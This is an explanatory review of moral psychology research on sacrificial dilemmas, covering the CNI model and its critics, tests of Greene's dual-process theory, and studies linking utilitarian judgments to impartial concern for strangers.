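### The CNI model

In every dilemma in these studies, participants decide whether to do something harmful. Someone who dislikes intervening in anything will therefore say no each time and get a *D* of 1, just like someone who firmly believes in a rule against harm. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) tried to distinguish the two by adding dilemmas in which a moral rule requires action. Its CNI model estimates sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to moral norms (*N*) and a general preference for inaction (*I*).

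They wrote six stories, each in four versions. In one story, depending on the version, a surgeon could either kill a comatose patient and transplant his organs or stop another surgeon from doing so. The last two columns show how many of the 201 participants in one study said it was acceptable to act, in this story and on average across all six.

| Act | Purpose of the transplants | Rule | Better outcome | This story | All six |
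|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the patient | Save lives | Forbids acting | From acting | 26% | 51% |
| Kill the patient | Treat lesser health problems | Forbids acting | From not acting | 20% | 29% |
| Stop the other surgeon | Treat lesser health problems | Requires acting | From acting | 78% | 68% |
| Stop the other surgeon | Save lives | Requires acting | From not acting | 67% | 49% |

The model's decision tree resembles the one for process dissociation. With probability *C*, a participant decides by consequences and chooses the option with the better outcome. If consequences don't decide her answer, she follows the rule with probability *N*, which means refusing to kill in one pair of versions and preventing the killing in the other. If the rule doesn't decide it either, she chooses inaction with probability *I* and action otherwise, so an *I* above 0.5 indicates a preference for inaction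 and an *I* below 0.5 a preference for action.

The averages in the last column allow rough estimates of *C* and *N*. Better outcomes raised approval of acting by 22 points when the rule forbade it and by 19 when the rule required it, so *C* is about 0.20. Approval was also 17 to 20 points higher when the rule required acting than when it forbade it, so rules account for about 18% of all answers. That is about 23% of the answers not determined by consequences, so *N* is about 0.23. On this model, neither consequences nor rules determined the remaining 61% of answers, which split almost evenly between action and inaction.

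*On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2020) reports values of *I*, the general preference for inaction, between 0.44 and 0.61 for all 16 groups of participants in eight studies, so participants had no strong general preference for doing nothing. When participants said whether they would perform an act instead of whether it was acceptable, *I* rose from 0.48 to 0.61 in one study and from 0.44 to 0.58 in another. Their sensitivity to norms fell, but the fall was statistically significant in only one of the studies. Someone who says she wouldn't push the man off the footbridge may therefore be reluctant to get involved without being more attached to the rule against killing. Mental distraction during the task also raised *I* without reliably changing *C*, the sensitivity to consequences, which matters for Greene's dual-process theory.

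The clearest result again concerned psychopathy. In one study, the quarter of participants with the highest psychopathy scores had an *N* of 0.00, compared with 0.36 for those with low scores. Their *C* was also lower, at 0.13 compared with 0.27, and they were slightly more willing to act. Their indifference to rules made them accept more sacrifices in ordinary dilemmas, even though they cared less about outcomes.

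Researchers have since applied the model to many topics. Gawronski and Ng's 2024 review, *Beyond Trolleyology*, covers its findings and critics and compares it with other ways of separating the influences on a judgment. Results don't always agree. *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Chinese study in which people under more stress preferred inaction more but were no more or less sensitive to consequences or norms. Chen and colleagues found that people who reported more stress were less sensitive to norms and more sensitive to consequences. They point out that the standard model gives estimates only for groups, because 24 dilemmas are too few to measure one person. In response, researchers have written more dilemmas and developed statistical methods that give individual scores.

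### Baron and Goodwin's criticisms

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, deny that a preference for inaction is separate from deontological thinking. "First, do no harm" is a deontological rule, and anyone who applies it consistently will look biased against action. Parents who refuse a beneficial vaccine only because they dislike acting still choose the worse outcome for a reason that utilitarians reject. Gawronski and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that refusing to act and following rules that sometimes require action are different patterns of response with different causes.

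People object to certain kinds of action rather than to action in general, as the vaccine studies also suggest. In an experiment Baron and Goodwin describe, a missile is heading for an airliner. A commander can order a small plane into the missile's path, or order the airliner to turn so that the missile hits a small plane behind it. Participants strongly preferred doing nothing to ordering the small plane into the missile's path, but they objected much less to ordering the airliner to turn. Both orders are actions that result in the missile hitting a small plane, so a general dislike of acting can't explain the difference.

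Baron and Goodwin's other main criticism is that the dilemmas in the two halves of the design differ in more than whether the rule forbids or requires action. The rule against killing a patient is much stronger than any rule that requires a surgeon to stop a colleague from killing one. Stopping a colleague may also have effects that the story doesn't mention, such as weakening lines of authority.

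Baron and Goodwin were especially suspicious of answers that went against both the rule and the better outcome, which they call "perverse". In the study summarised in the table, 29% of answers approved of acting when both considerations opposed it, and 32% rejected acting when both favoured it. They asked 100 people to judge several stories and to say which option the rules favoured and which had the better outcome. One of the original stories concerned a foreign student with a rare virus. By the researchers' classification, 26% of answers were perverse when both considerations opposed acting, and 40% when both favoured it. By the participants' own classification, the figures were 7% and 9%. Some participants had thought of other solutions, such as flying in specialists.

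This suggests that many apparently perverse answers came from disagreement about the story, but the participants' classifications are not fully reliable either. In a second experiment, Baron and Goodwin included dilemmas in which the rule and the better outcome favoured different options, yet participants tended to say that they favoured the same one. Participants may have adjusted their view of the rule or the outcome to suit their choice. If so, few of their answers would look perverse by their own classification, however they had reached them. Carelessness also produced some perverse answers, since people who answered faster gave more of them.

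Gawronski and colleagues reply that people can follow a rule without being able to name it, as Cushman's respondents did when they judged harm used as a means. They also checked the six stories and found a fault in one, about paying a ransom for a kidnapped journalist. The supposed change of rule in that story had no effect on judgments in six of the eight studies and the opposite of the intended effect in the other two. They now advise researchers to drop the story, but dropping it changed the statistical conclusion for only one of 24 comparisons between groups. Putting norms before consequences in the tree changed the conclusion for only three. The model had also fitted the data in 21 of their 23 published studies.

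In a second article, *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2021) concede that the model fits well, but use invented figures to show that a well-fitting model can still give wrong estimates. Suppose that people approve of acting in 50%, 10%, 90% and 50% of the four kinds of dilemma, in the order of the table above. Then *C* is 0.40, *N* is 0.67 and *I* is 0.50. If the rules requiring action are weaker than the researchers intended, and approval falls by 20 percentage points in the last two kinds, *C* is still 0.40, but *N* falls to 0.33 and *I* rises to 0.75. These people would seem to care less about rules and to prefer inaction, even though only the stories have changed.

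They also consider perfectly clear dilemmas. Suppose that when participants choose between the two ways of screening for colon cancer, half of their answers favour equality, half favour saving more lives, and none are perverse. *C* would be 0.5 and *N* would be 1, because rules would determine every answer that consequences didn't, leaving none from which to estimate *I*. The model can therefore measure a preference for inaction only if some people give answers that neither the rule nor the outcome supports.

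These objections most weaken claims about the exact sizes of *C*, *N* and *I* and about small differences between groups. They weaken the psychopathy result less, because process dissociation also linked antisocial traits to a weaker rejection of harm. But both methods rely on dilemmas with a supposedly obvious answer, and callous participants may have read those dilemmas differently or less carefully.

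### The invariance assumption

To estimate *C* and *N*, researchers assume that each has the same value in all four kinds of dilemma. The original results give some reason to doubt this. One story involves torturing a suspect who has either kidnapped children or stolen paintings. In the study described above, 66% of participants accepted torture when the crime was kidnapping and 16% when it was theft, a difference of 49 points before rounding. Changing the crime made a difference of only 24 points when participants judged whether to stop a partner from torturing the suspect. In all eight studies, outcomes affected judgments of torture more than judgments of stopping it. Some other stories showed the opposite pattern, so the effects of outcomes were almost equal when averaged across the six stories, and the model fitted the averages well.

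Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2023), in *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, tested the assumption directly by letting participants skip a dilemma. With only two possible answers, the four kinds of dilemma give researchers four percentages from which to estimate three probabilities, which leaves little information for checking whether those probabilities stay the same. Adding a third answer doubles the number of independent percentages to eight. The assumption failed this test. Process dissociation relies on the same assumption, so Conway and Gawronski's measure is open to the same doubt.

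Their result makes it risky to treat *C* or *N* as a fixed quantity that someone brings to every case, though it doesn't show that people are indifferent to consequences or rules. *Norm conflicts and morality* (Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, 2026) has since proposed a replacement that allows for changes in the probabilities and for participants who feel torn between the utilitarian and deontological answers. The paper also uses a task involving arguments to find out which view participants hold on reflection.

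### Both sensitivities in the same people

A mixture of pure utilitarians and pure rule-followers would produce an average *C* and *N* above zero, so these averages don't prove that individuals care about both consequences and rules. Process dissociation gives better evidence because it scores each person. If people fell into those two groups, *U* and *D* would have a strong negative correlation. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* cites an analysis of 40 studies in which the average correlation was only 0.10. In its own first experiment, with 61 students, the correlation was −0.45, which leaves about 80% of the variation unexplained. No student in that experiment accepted harm more often when it didn't improve the overall outcome than when it did, and the average *U* and *D* were well above zero for every group in all three experiments.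 Most people therefore seem to be sensitive to both outcomes and harm.

A strict utilitarian who agreed with the researchers about the outcomes would accept every harm that led to a better outcome and reject every harm that didn't, giving a *U* of 1. The group averages in those experiments ran from 0.23 to 0.55. Careless answers or doubts about the stories may account for some of the shortfall, but they would also have to explain why participants rejected harm so much more often than they accepted it when outcomes didn't decide their answers. A positive *U* doesn't show that anyone is adding up welfare, because someone who believes that killing is wrong except to prevent a disaster would also have one.

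Paul Conway thinks research on dilemmas shouldn't be used to decide whether ordinary people are utilitarians. In his essay for the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, he accepts that philosophers who call themselves consequentialists endorse more sacrifices than other philosophers do, but he argues that a layperson who endorses a sacrifice doesn't necessarily share their theory. He compares the layperson's judgment to a choice between a house and an apartment. People weigh cost, size, location and how much they like each place, and nobody would explain their choice by a belief in "apartmentness". He thinks dilemmas are useful because they help psychologists find out which mental processes lead people to accept or reject harm.

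The models only partly separate concern for outcomes from respect for rules. Conway and colleagues wrote in 2024 that *U* and *D* describe patterns of response, each of which may result from several processes. In a commentary on Conway's essay, Guy Kahane agrees that laypeople don't apply a theory to these cases, but asks what they are doing when they think hard and accept a sacrifice, since they surely don't need much effort to see that five is more than one.

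Conway's argument is a reason not to treat people as believers in utilitarianism, but the computing claim is about mental processes, so his evidence is still relevant to it. If people judged only by total welfare, they wouldn't become more willing to sacrifice a man because he had started the fire, unless they thought his guilt affected how much his death would reduce welfare.

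## Experiments on reflection, time pressure and the brain

Kahane asks what people are doing when they think hard and accept a sacrifice. According to Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, they are weighing the lives saved against the lives lost while holding back an emotional reaction against killing. Researchers have tested the theory by scanning people's brains, studying patients with brain damage, and making it easier or harder for people to think before they answer.

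### Two claims in one theory

Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, divides the theory into two claims:

- Deontological judgments come from automatic processes, which are fast, effortless and unconscious.
- Utilitarian judgments come from controlled processes, which are slow, effortful and conscious.

Greene claims that a gut reaction makes people refuse to push the man, and that anyone who would push him has reasoned about it. Either claim could be true without the other. If all moral judgments were automatic, the first would be true and the second false, so evidence for the first does not establish the second. Greene's view that the automatic responses are emotional is a further claim. On Mikhail's account, for example, moral judgments are automatic but need not involve emotion.

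Greene's theory attributes welfare reasoning to deliberation and deontological responses to emotion, and treats both as normal parts of moral thinking. On this account, the switch case arouses little emotion, so most people follow the reasoning, while the footbridge case arouses a good deal, so most people refuse. The theory therefore applies the computing claim only to deliberation, and doesn't hold that people are utilitarians at heart. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) doesn't present even these two processes together as a complete account of moral psychology.

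Nearly all the evidence comes from sacrificial dilemmas. Kahane (2014), in *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality*, points out that utilitarians disagree with common sense on many other questions, including deserved punishment and special duties to family. Even if deliberation led people to push the man off the footbridge, it might not lead them to give up their common-sense beliefs about punishment and family.

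### Brain scans and response times

In 2001, Greene and his co-workers scanned people's brains while they judged "impersonal" dilemmas, such as the switch case, and "personal" ones, such as the footbridge case. In a personal dilemma, someone does serious bodily harm to a particular person by some means other than deflecting an existing threat. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and the angular gyrus, which researchers at the time linked to emotion. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that support working memory. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) describes the study in detail.

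In the second of two experiments, Greene's team also measured response times. Participants took longer to call a personal harm "appropriate" than "inappropriate". The team compared this to the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. On this interpretation, people are slow to approve of pushing because they must first overcome an emotional response.

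The 2001 scans compared brain activity between stories rather than between answers, so they couldn't show whether people who approved of a harm used different parts of the brain from people who rejected it. *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (Greene, Nystrom and colleagues, 2004) compared the two answers in difficult personal dilemmas, such as the crying baby story. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which supports abstract reasoning and self-control, was more active when participants accepted the harm than when they rejected it. The anterior cingulate cortex, which many researchers think detects conflict, was more active in difficult dilemmas than in easy ones.

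These results fit Greene's theory, but also other theories. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is active in many kinds of decision, so someone weighing a duty to rescue against a duty not to kill might use it as much as someone adding up lives. In the 2004 study, activity in an area linked to emotion also predicted utilitarian responses. Greene's team acknowledged that this counted against an "overly simple" pairing of utilitarian judgments with cognition and other judgments with emotion.

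A group led by the psychologist Jonathan McGuire reanalysed the 2001 response times one dilemma at a time and found that a few stories had produced the effect. Fewer than 5% of participants had accepted the harm in those stories, and the predicted pattern disappeared when the group left those stories out. Greene's *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction* (2009) accepted that McGuire's group had overturned his interpretation of the response times, but defended the theory on other evidence.

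Quinlan and Cohen add that the theory never clearly implied the pattern. If people give whichever answer is ready first, they will usually give the emotional one before the slower process can interfere. If they wait for both processes to finish, they should be slow both to refuse and to approve. To predict response times, Greene would have to specify how the two processes compete.

### Patients with brain damage

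In 2007, Michael Koenigs and his co-workers reported on six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Such patients have weaker social emotions. In "high-conflict" personal dilemmas, which divide ordinary respondents, the six accepted more sacrifices than comparison participants did. A review of later research, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, reports that these patients usually judge other moral dilemmas normally. When a dilemma involves doing serious bodily harm, they decide faster than other people and sweat less, which indicates weaker emotional arousal.

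This is good evidence that emotion contributes to the usual refusal. Research on a different kind of brain damage also supports this. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) examined patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure best known for its role in memory. The patients approved of sacrifices less often than comparison participants did, and their skin responses showed more emotional arousal.

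The evidence gives much less support to the claim that utilitarian responses require slow reasoning. The patients give these responses more often and also faster, which they shouldn't if the claim were true. Greene attributes their speed to feeling little aversion to the harm, which leaves them no conflict to resolve. Kahane replies that the effort healthy people make then can't consist of comparing five lives with one, since the patients make that comparison quickly. Many of the patients also have damage to the part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex that was more active during utilitarian responses in the 2004 study.

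The damage also doesn't turn people into utilitarians. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that patients with ventromedial damage refused unfair offers more often than other people did, although refusing left both players worse off. In sacrificial dilemmas, the patients may simply mind harming people less, which is how researchers using process dissociation explained the responses of people with antisocial traits.

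### Distraction and time limits

Brain scans show only that an area is active when someone gives an answer. To test whether reasoning produces the answer, researchers can interfere with the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment* (2008), Greene, Morelli and colleagues had 82 students judge high-conflict dilemmas. Some also had to watch a stream of digits and press a key whenever a 5 appeared. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* explains that if utilitarian judgments need controlled thinking, distracted participants should make fewer of them and take longer over each.

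As predicted, the distraction delayed utilitarian responses, by about three-quarters of a second, and did not delay deontological ones. But participants gave utilitarian responses just as often with the distraction as without it. The delay suggests that accepting a sacrifice takes some mental effort, but it doesn't show that people would have refused if they had been unable to make that effort.

A larger study found no effect on answers either. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) had 543 people answer quickly and 559 others wait before answering. The hurried group gave utilitarian responses in 48.6% of dilemmas and the delayed group in 45.3%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what Greene's theory predicts. A separate experiment with a distracting task also found no reliable difference.

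Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants in total. In these studies, researchers distracted people, tired or stressed them, limited or extended their time, or encouraged them to rely on reasoning or intuition. Positive numbers in the table mean more deliberation went with more utilitarian responses, as Greene's theory predicts. The effect size *g* is close to the *d* used earlier.

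| Studies | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Personal dilemmas only | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| Successful check that the method affected thinking | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Process dissociation (effect on *U*) | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| All, corrected for apparently missing studies | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.05 |

An effect of 0.06 is tiny. If half of people would accept a sacrifice when distracted, about 52% would accept it when free to think. At the upper end of the interval, the figure would be 55%. Small studies with results against Greene's theory also seem to be missing from the published literature, and correcting for this removes the average effect.

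Defenders of the theory can point to the studies with a successful check, where the effect was small but statistically significant, though not reliably different from the effect in the other studies. They can also say that most of the methods failed to change how people think, but that objection equally undermines the studies that seemed to support Greene. A better defence is that results varied much more than chance would explain, so an average near zero could hide real effects in opposite directions.

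Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon asked people to consider killing one person to save either five or 500, and had some of them memorise a complicated pattern of dots at the same time. The harder memory task reduced approval when five lives were at stake but not when 500 were. This suggests that people can recognise a large enough benefit without much thought. But critics pointed out that the number of lives affected answers only when people were distracted or hurried. If people work out total welfare by deliberating, the difference between five and 500 should matter at least as much when they have time to think. This objection isn't decisive, because someone who already says yes to killing one to save five can only say yes again for 500.

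### Distraction when the sacrifice requires no action

Distraction may also change how willing people are to act, whatever the consequences, as the CNI studies suggested. Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, tested this with two versions of each dilemma. In one version of the trolley dilemma, participants decided whether to divert a trolley from five people toward one. In the other, a friend was about to divert it, and participants decided whether to stop him. The utilitarian response was to act in the first version and to do nothing in the second.

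The researchers analysed answers from 97 Chinese university students. Each student judged four dilemmas in both versions while remembering an easy or a difficult pattern of dots.

| Version | Utilitarian, easy pattern | Utilitarian, difficult pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Perform the sacrifice | 57% | 71% |
| Let someone else perform it | 75% | 70% |

The difficult task made students more willing to perform the sacrifice themselves, the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts. The small change in the other version was not statistically significant. A general preference for inaction can't explain these results, since it would have lowered the first percentage and raised the second. Zheng and colleagues suggest that students with attention to spare thought more about their responsibility for the death. If so, reluctance to cause harm by acting depends partly on deliberation.

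In a second study, with 98 students, the people to be sacrificed included a relative, such as the participant's brother. Students chose to save the larger group in 50% of cases with the difficult pattern and 34% with the easy one. This might mean that concern for the group came easily, but random answers would also produce 50%. Random answering can't explain the first study, where distraction moved answers further from an even split. Both studies were small, though, and asked what people would do rather than what was right, so they are weaker evidence than Rehren's combined result.

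### First answers and second thoughts

In *The intuitive greater good*, Bago and De Neys (2019) tested whether people correct an initial deontological response. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind for each dilemma, then thought about the dilemma and answered again. In the last of the four studies, for example, they gave the first answer against a deadline while remembering a pattern of dots. Quinlan and Cohen report approximate figures for the first three combinations of first and final answers below, which leave about 5% for the fourth.

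| First answer | Final answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | 74% |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | 11% |
| Deontological | Deontological | 10% |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | 5% |

About seven in eight of the final utilitarian responses had been utilitarian from the start, so most people who gave them did not need to correct a deontological intuition. Deliberation may still have had a small effect, since the share of utilitarian responses rose from 79% to 85%, and people who started with a deontological response changed their minds about half the time. But random mistakes made in a hurry could explain that rise, because they would bring the first responses closer to an even split.

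The final figure of 85% is also far above the usual rate for the footbridge case, so the results are strongest for dilemmas in which most people accept the sacrifice. Greene's theory never implied that people had to overcome emotion in all of those dilemmas.

Burcu Gürçay and Jonathan Baron drew a similar conclusion from response times. They proposed that people usually have both answers available and are slow to decide when the considerations are closely balanced, whichever answer they choose. A person may therefore approve quickly if the decision is easy, or take a long time to refuse if torn.

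Evidence on differences between people is more favourable to Greene. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) reports eight studies with 4,204 participants, using questionnaires, reasoning tasks and measures of brain anatomy. People who reasoned better, or were more inclined to reason, gave more utilitarian responses. In the studies that used process dissociation, they were more responsive to outcomes but no less averse to causing harm. This counts against the suggestion that good reasoners accept sacrifices only because they care less about harming people.

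Yet Patil and colleagues agree that experiments that tried to change how people think had given inconsistent results. They list Greene's own 2008 experiment among those that did not show the predicted pattern, because distraction didn't reduce the number of utilitarian responses.

Both sets of findings could be true. Someone who enjoys working through problems may have thought about similar choices before, so the utilitarian response now comes to her immediately, and distracting her for a minute wouldn't change it. People who reason well may also differ in other ways that influence their moral views, such as education. Giving more weight to outcomes doesn't make them strict utilitarians, because the reflective people in Royzman's studies tended to think a sacrifice was optional rather than required.

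Asking people for reasons can strengthen their attachment to rules. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes three experiments by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. Some participants had to think about reasons for their answers, while others relied on their intuitions. In the CNI model analysis, those who thought about reasons were more sensitive to moral norms in all three experiments, but more sensitive to consequences only in the second. In the third experiment, another group thought carefully about their intuitions and did not become more sensitive to norms, so spending time on reflection was not enough to produce the effect.

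These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that deontological responses are mainly emotional reactions that reflection weakens. But the researchers did not control which reasons people thought of. "Killing is wrong" is a reason almost anyone can give, so asking for reasons may have led people to choose answers that were easy to justify. The estimates also depend on the CNI model's disputed invariance assumption.

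### Kahane's objection and Greene's reply

Kahane thinks the earlier experiments confused whether a response is utilitarian with whether it is counterintuitive. Researchers compared utilitarian responses that most people find counterintuitive, such as pushing the man, with deontological responses that most people find intuitive. Accepting a counterintuitive conclusion may take effort whatever the conclusion is. To separate the two factors, researchers also need cases in which the deontological response is the counterintuitive one. For example, Immanuel Kant held that one must not lie even to prevent a murder, while most people think it obvious that one should lie.

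Kahane and his colleagues included such cases in a brain-imaging study. They first asked 18 people for unreflective judgments and called a response intuitive if at least 13 of them gave it. Another group then judged the dilemmas in a scanner. The researchers compared brain activity for each counterintuitive response with activity for the opposite, intuitive one. The resulting patterns were very similar for refusing to lie to prevent harm and for agreeing to push the man. They depended much more on whether a response was intuitive than on whether it was utilitarian.

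Participants found the counterintuitive judgments more difficult, and a brain area linked to emotional conflict and guilt was more active when they made them. But they took no longer to make these judgments, and their dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was no more active, even when the researchers compared only the utilitarian and deontological responses to cases like the footbridge. The study therefore failed to reproduce Greene's 2004 result and gave only limited support to the idea that counterintuitive judgments require controlled thinking.

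Kahane thinks people who approve of pushing use the effort to weigh a duty to save lives against a duty not to kill, and decide that the first is stronger in this case. A strict utilitarian would have no second duty to weigh. If those who approve were instead suppressing a feeling that they thought had no moral weight, they should say that pushing is required, and they should ignore the same feeling in other dilemmas. Few do either. They may differ from other people only in how many lives they think it takes to outweigh the prohibition, such as five rather than fifty. Weighing two duties would also explain why they often feel guilty about accepting the sacrifice.

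Finding more deliberation behind utilitarian responses also doesn't show that deliberation makes those responses likely. Suppose that 100 people consider the footbridge case. Seventy refuse at once, and the other 30 think it over, after which 10 approve of pushing and 20 refuse. Every utilitarian response came from deliberation and most refusals came from intuition, yet two-thirds of the people who deliberated refused.

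Greene told Kahane privately that he had meant his theory as the more general claim about intuitive and counterintuitive judgments. Kahane objects that Greene hadn't presented it that way, and that the general claim is close to a truism and doesn't support utilitarianism. Greene also replied with evidence in a 2014 paper with Joseph Paxton and Tommaso Bruni, which questioned whether the deontological responses in Kahane's study were counterintuitive. People who refuse to tell a helpful lie may have an unusually strong aversion to lying, and so don't have to overcome an intuition to refuse. Patil and colleagues list the paper among studies that found more utilitarian responses in people who reason more.

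Kahane answers that Paxton's team linked reflection to utilitarian responses using personal dilemmas in which the victim would die anyway. Many deontologists accept a sacrifice in such cases, so reflective participants might have noticed a good deontological reason for it. A clearer test would distract people while they decide whether to tell a lie that prevents harm. Distraction should make them refuse less often if refusing takes effort, but not if refusing comes from a strong aversion to lying.

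Greene has since given up part of the theory. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), he accepts De Neys's argument that sacrificial dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one. He still thinks distinct emotional and rational processes produce the conflicting responses, and relies mainly on the studies of patients with brain damage. Those studies show most clearly that emotion contributes to refusals, and are weaker evidence that people who approve of the sacrifice are calculating total welfare.

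### The baseline if either answer can be fast or slow

According to the original theory, people's first response to the footbridge case is deontological, and they need to think to reach a utilitarian one. Someone who believes that human psychology is fundamentally utilitarian could say that emotion is interfering with people's real reasoning. An opponent could say that the first response shows what ordinary morality is like, and that people go beyond it only with unusual effort. Both use the order of the responses to decide which one needs explaining.

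If a person's first response can be either to save the larger number or to refuse to kill, neither argument works. People who immediately want to save the larger number haven't had to overcome their ordinary moral thinking. A utilitarian also can't dismiss a refusal as a hasty emotional reaction if the person still refuses after thinking about it. Researchers would have to explain both responses, including why some people find it obvious that they should save five and others find it obvious that they shouldn't kill one.

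A quick utilitarian response would be compatible with the computing claim, since people can estimate quantities without noticing. But a person might also respond quickly because she feels a duty to rescue people and sees that more of them are on one track. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask for a quick answer and then a second one, while varying how much each victim stands to lose, for example by describing some as already close to death. Someone estimating welfare should take these differences into account in her first answer, while someone who feels a duty to rescue as many people as possible would count every victim equally.

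Even if utilitarian responses did need more thought, that would not settle which response is right. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, criticises the assumption that deliberate thinking is correct by definition. People can reach a bad conclusion after deliberating, and someone who has thought about a promise many times may recognise at once that she ought to keep it.

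## Studies of impartial concern for strangers

A person who accepts a sacrifice because she wants the greatest total welfare should also care about strangers' welfare in other situations. She should be more likely than most people to think that the well-off must help the poor abroad, and less inclined to put her own family or country first. Psychologists can test whether utilitarian responses to sacrificial dilemmas express this concern by checking whether people who give more of these responses are also more impartial in other situations.

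Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) ran this test in four online studies of Americans, reported in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*. A positive correlation between accepting sacrifices and impartial concern for strangers would fit a concern for the greater good. No correlation would suggest that people who accept sacrifices merely mind harming others less, and a negative one would suggest that they are more selfish or callous in general.

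### Accepting sacrifices and helping strangers

Participants judged dilemmas in which someone kills at close quarters, including the footbridge case, and answered questions about their character and other moral views. A positive number in the table means people who accepted more sacrifices scored higher on the measure.

| Study | Participants | Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | Psychopathic traits | 0.29 |
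| 1 | 194 | Tolerance of misconduct in business | 0.25 |
| 1 | 194 | Empathic concern | −0.14 (not quite significant) |
| 2 | 283 | Psychopathic traits | 0.22 |
| 2 | 283 | Belief that only self-interested action is rational | 0.16 |
| 2 | 283 | Identification with all humanity | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 2 | 283 | Imaginary gift to charity | −0.12 |
| 3 | 190 | Belief in duties to the distant poor and future generations | 0.01 (not significant) |
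| 4 | 232 | Choosing the greater good over oneself, family or country | 0.04 (not significant) |

In the second study, participants imagined receiving a $100 bonus, which they could keep or give anonymously to a charity for poor countries. Their employer would double whatever they gave. People who identified more with humanity gave more (*r* = 0.27), while people who accepted more sacrifices gave slightly less.

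The third study asked about moral views directly, for example whether people should help needier foreigners before their own compatriots. Someone could care about strangers and still doubt that foreign aid works, so the fourth study used seven stories that stated which choice would do more good. In one, a man can save either his mother or an important peace negotiator. Neither study found a link between impartial concern and accepting sacrifices, and both had enough participants to make a correlation above about 0.17 unlikely.

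The evidence that people who accept sacrifices care less about strangers is weaker. In four of the second study's eight dilemmas, the sacrifice also saved the participant's own life. Accepting the sacrifice had a correlation of −0.18 with the imaginary gift in those four dilemmas. In the four where only other people benefited, the correlation was −0.04, so those who accepted the sacrifice were about as generous as everyone else. Acceptance also correlated more strongly with belief in rational self-interest in the first four dilemmas (0.19) than in the other four (0.09). Someone who would kill to save herself and then keeps her bonus is acting in her own interest both times.

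Accepting sacrifices was still not linked to impartial concern when the researchers controlled for psychopathic traits, so those traits don't explain the missing link. In process dissociation analyses, the connection between psychopathic traits and accepting sacrifices reflected a weaker rejection of harm, and the third study didn't find the connection. In the second study, participants with more psychopathic traits said they would be more likely to carry out a sacrifice if they benefited from it, while personal benefit made no reliable difference to the other participants' answers. But the effect of personal benefit on judgments of whether the sacrifice was right didn't differ reliably between the two groups.

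The result on business misconduct can also be explained in more than one way. One question concerned an underpaid executive who pads his expenses by about $3,000 a year. Kahane and colleagues take tolerance of such behaviour as a sign of an amoral outlook, but it could equally come from a general reluctance to condemn. Gouiran and Cova measured this reluctance and found that it also made people more accepting of sacrifices.

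In the fourth study, participants could give real money to charity out of a $1 bonus. They gave 36 cents on average, and 41% gave nothing. Their judgments of the sacrificial dilemmas didn't predict how much they gave, but neither did their judgments of the seven stories about the greater good, so the sums may have been too small to reveal much about their moral outlook.

### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

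In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane and colleagues built a questionnaire to measure instrumental harm and impartial beneficence separately. They collected more than 200 items from earlier research, found that most were variants of the trolley cases, and added statements based on philosophical writing. Eleven moral philosophers, including the utilitarian Peter Singer and several opponents of utilitarianism, reviewed a list of 94 statements. The researchers then asked 960 people to rate their agreement with the remaining 77 on a scale from 1 to 7.

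They used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to accept or reject together. This produced four groups. The researchers dropped one about lying and promises, and another about absolute rules and traditional morality, partly because many people who aren't utilitarians also reject strict rules on these matters. Nine statements remained. The five on impartial beneficence say roughly that:

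- one must give up a leg if nothing else will save another person's life
- people should feel obliged to give a spare kidney to someone who needs it
- it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could do others a great deal of good
- people should not favour the well-being of those close to them
- failing to help someone is as wrong as harming them

The four on instrumental harm say roughly that:

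- it is right to harm one innocent person if this is necessary to help several others
- one may torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds
- a government should oppress people for a short time if nothing else will secure their happiness
- innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage so that more can live

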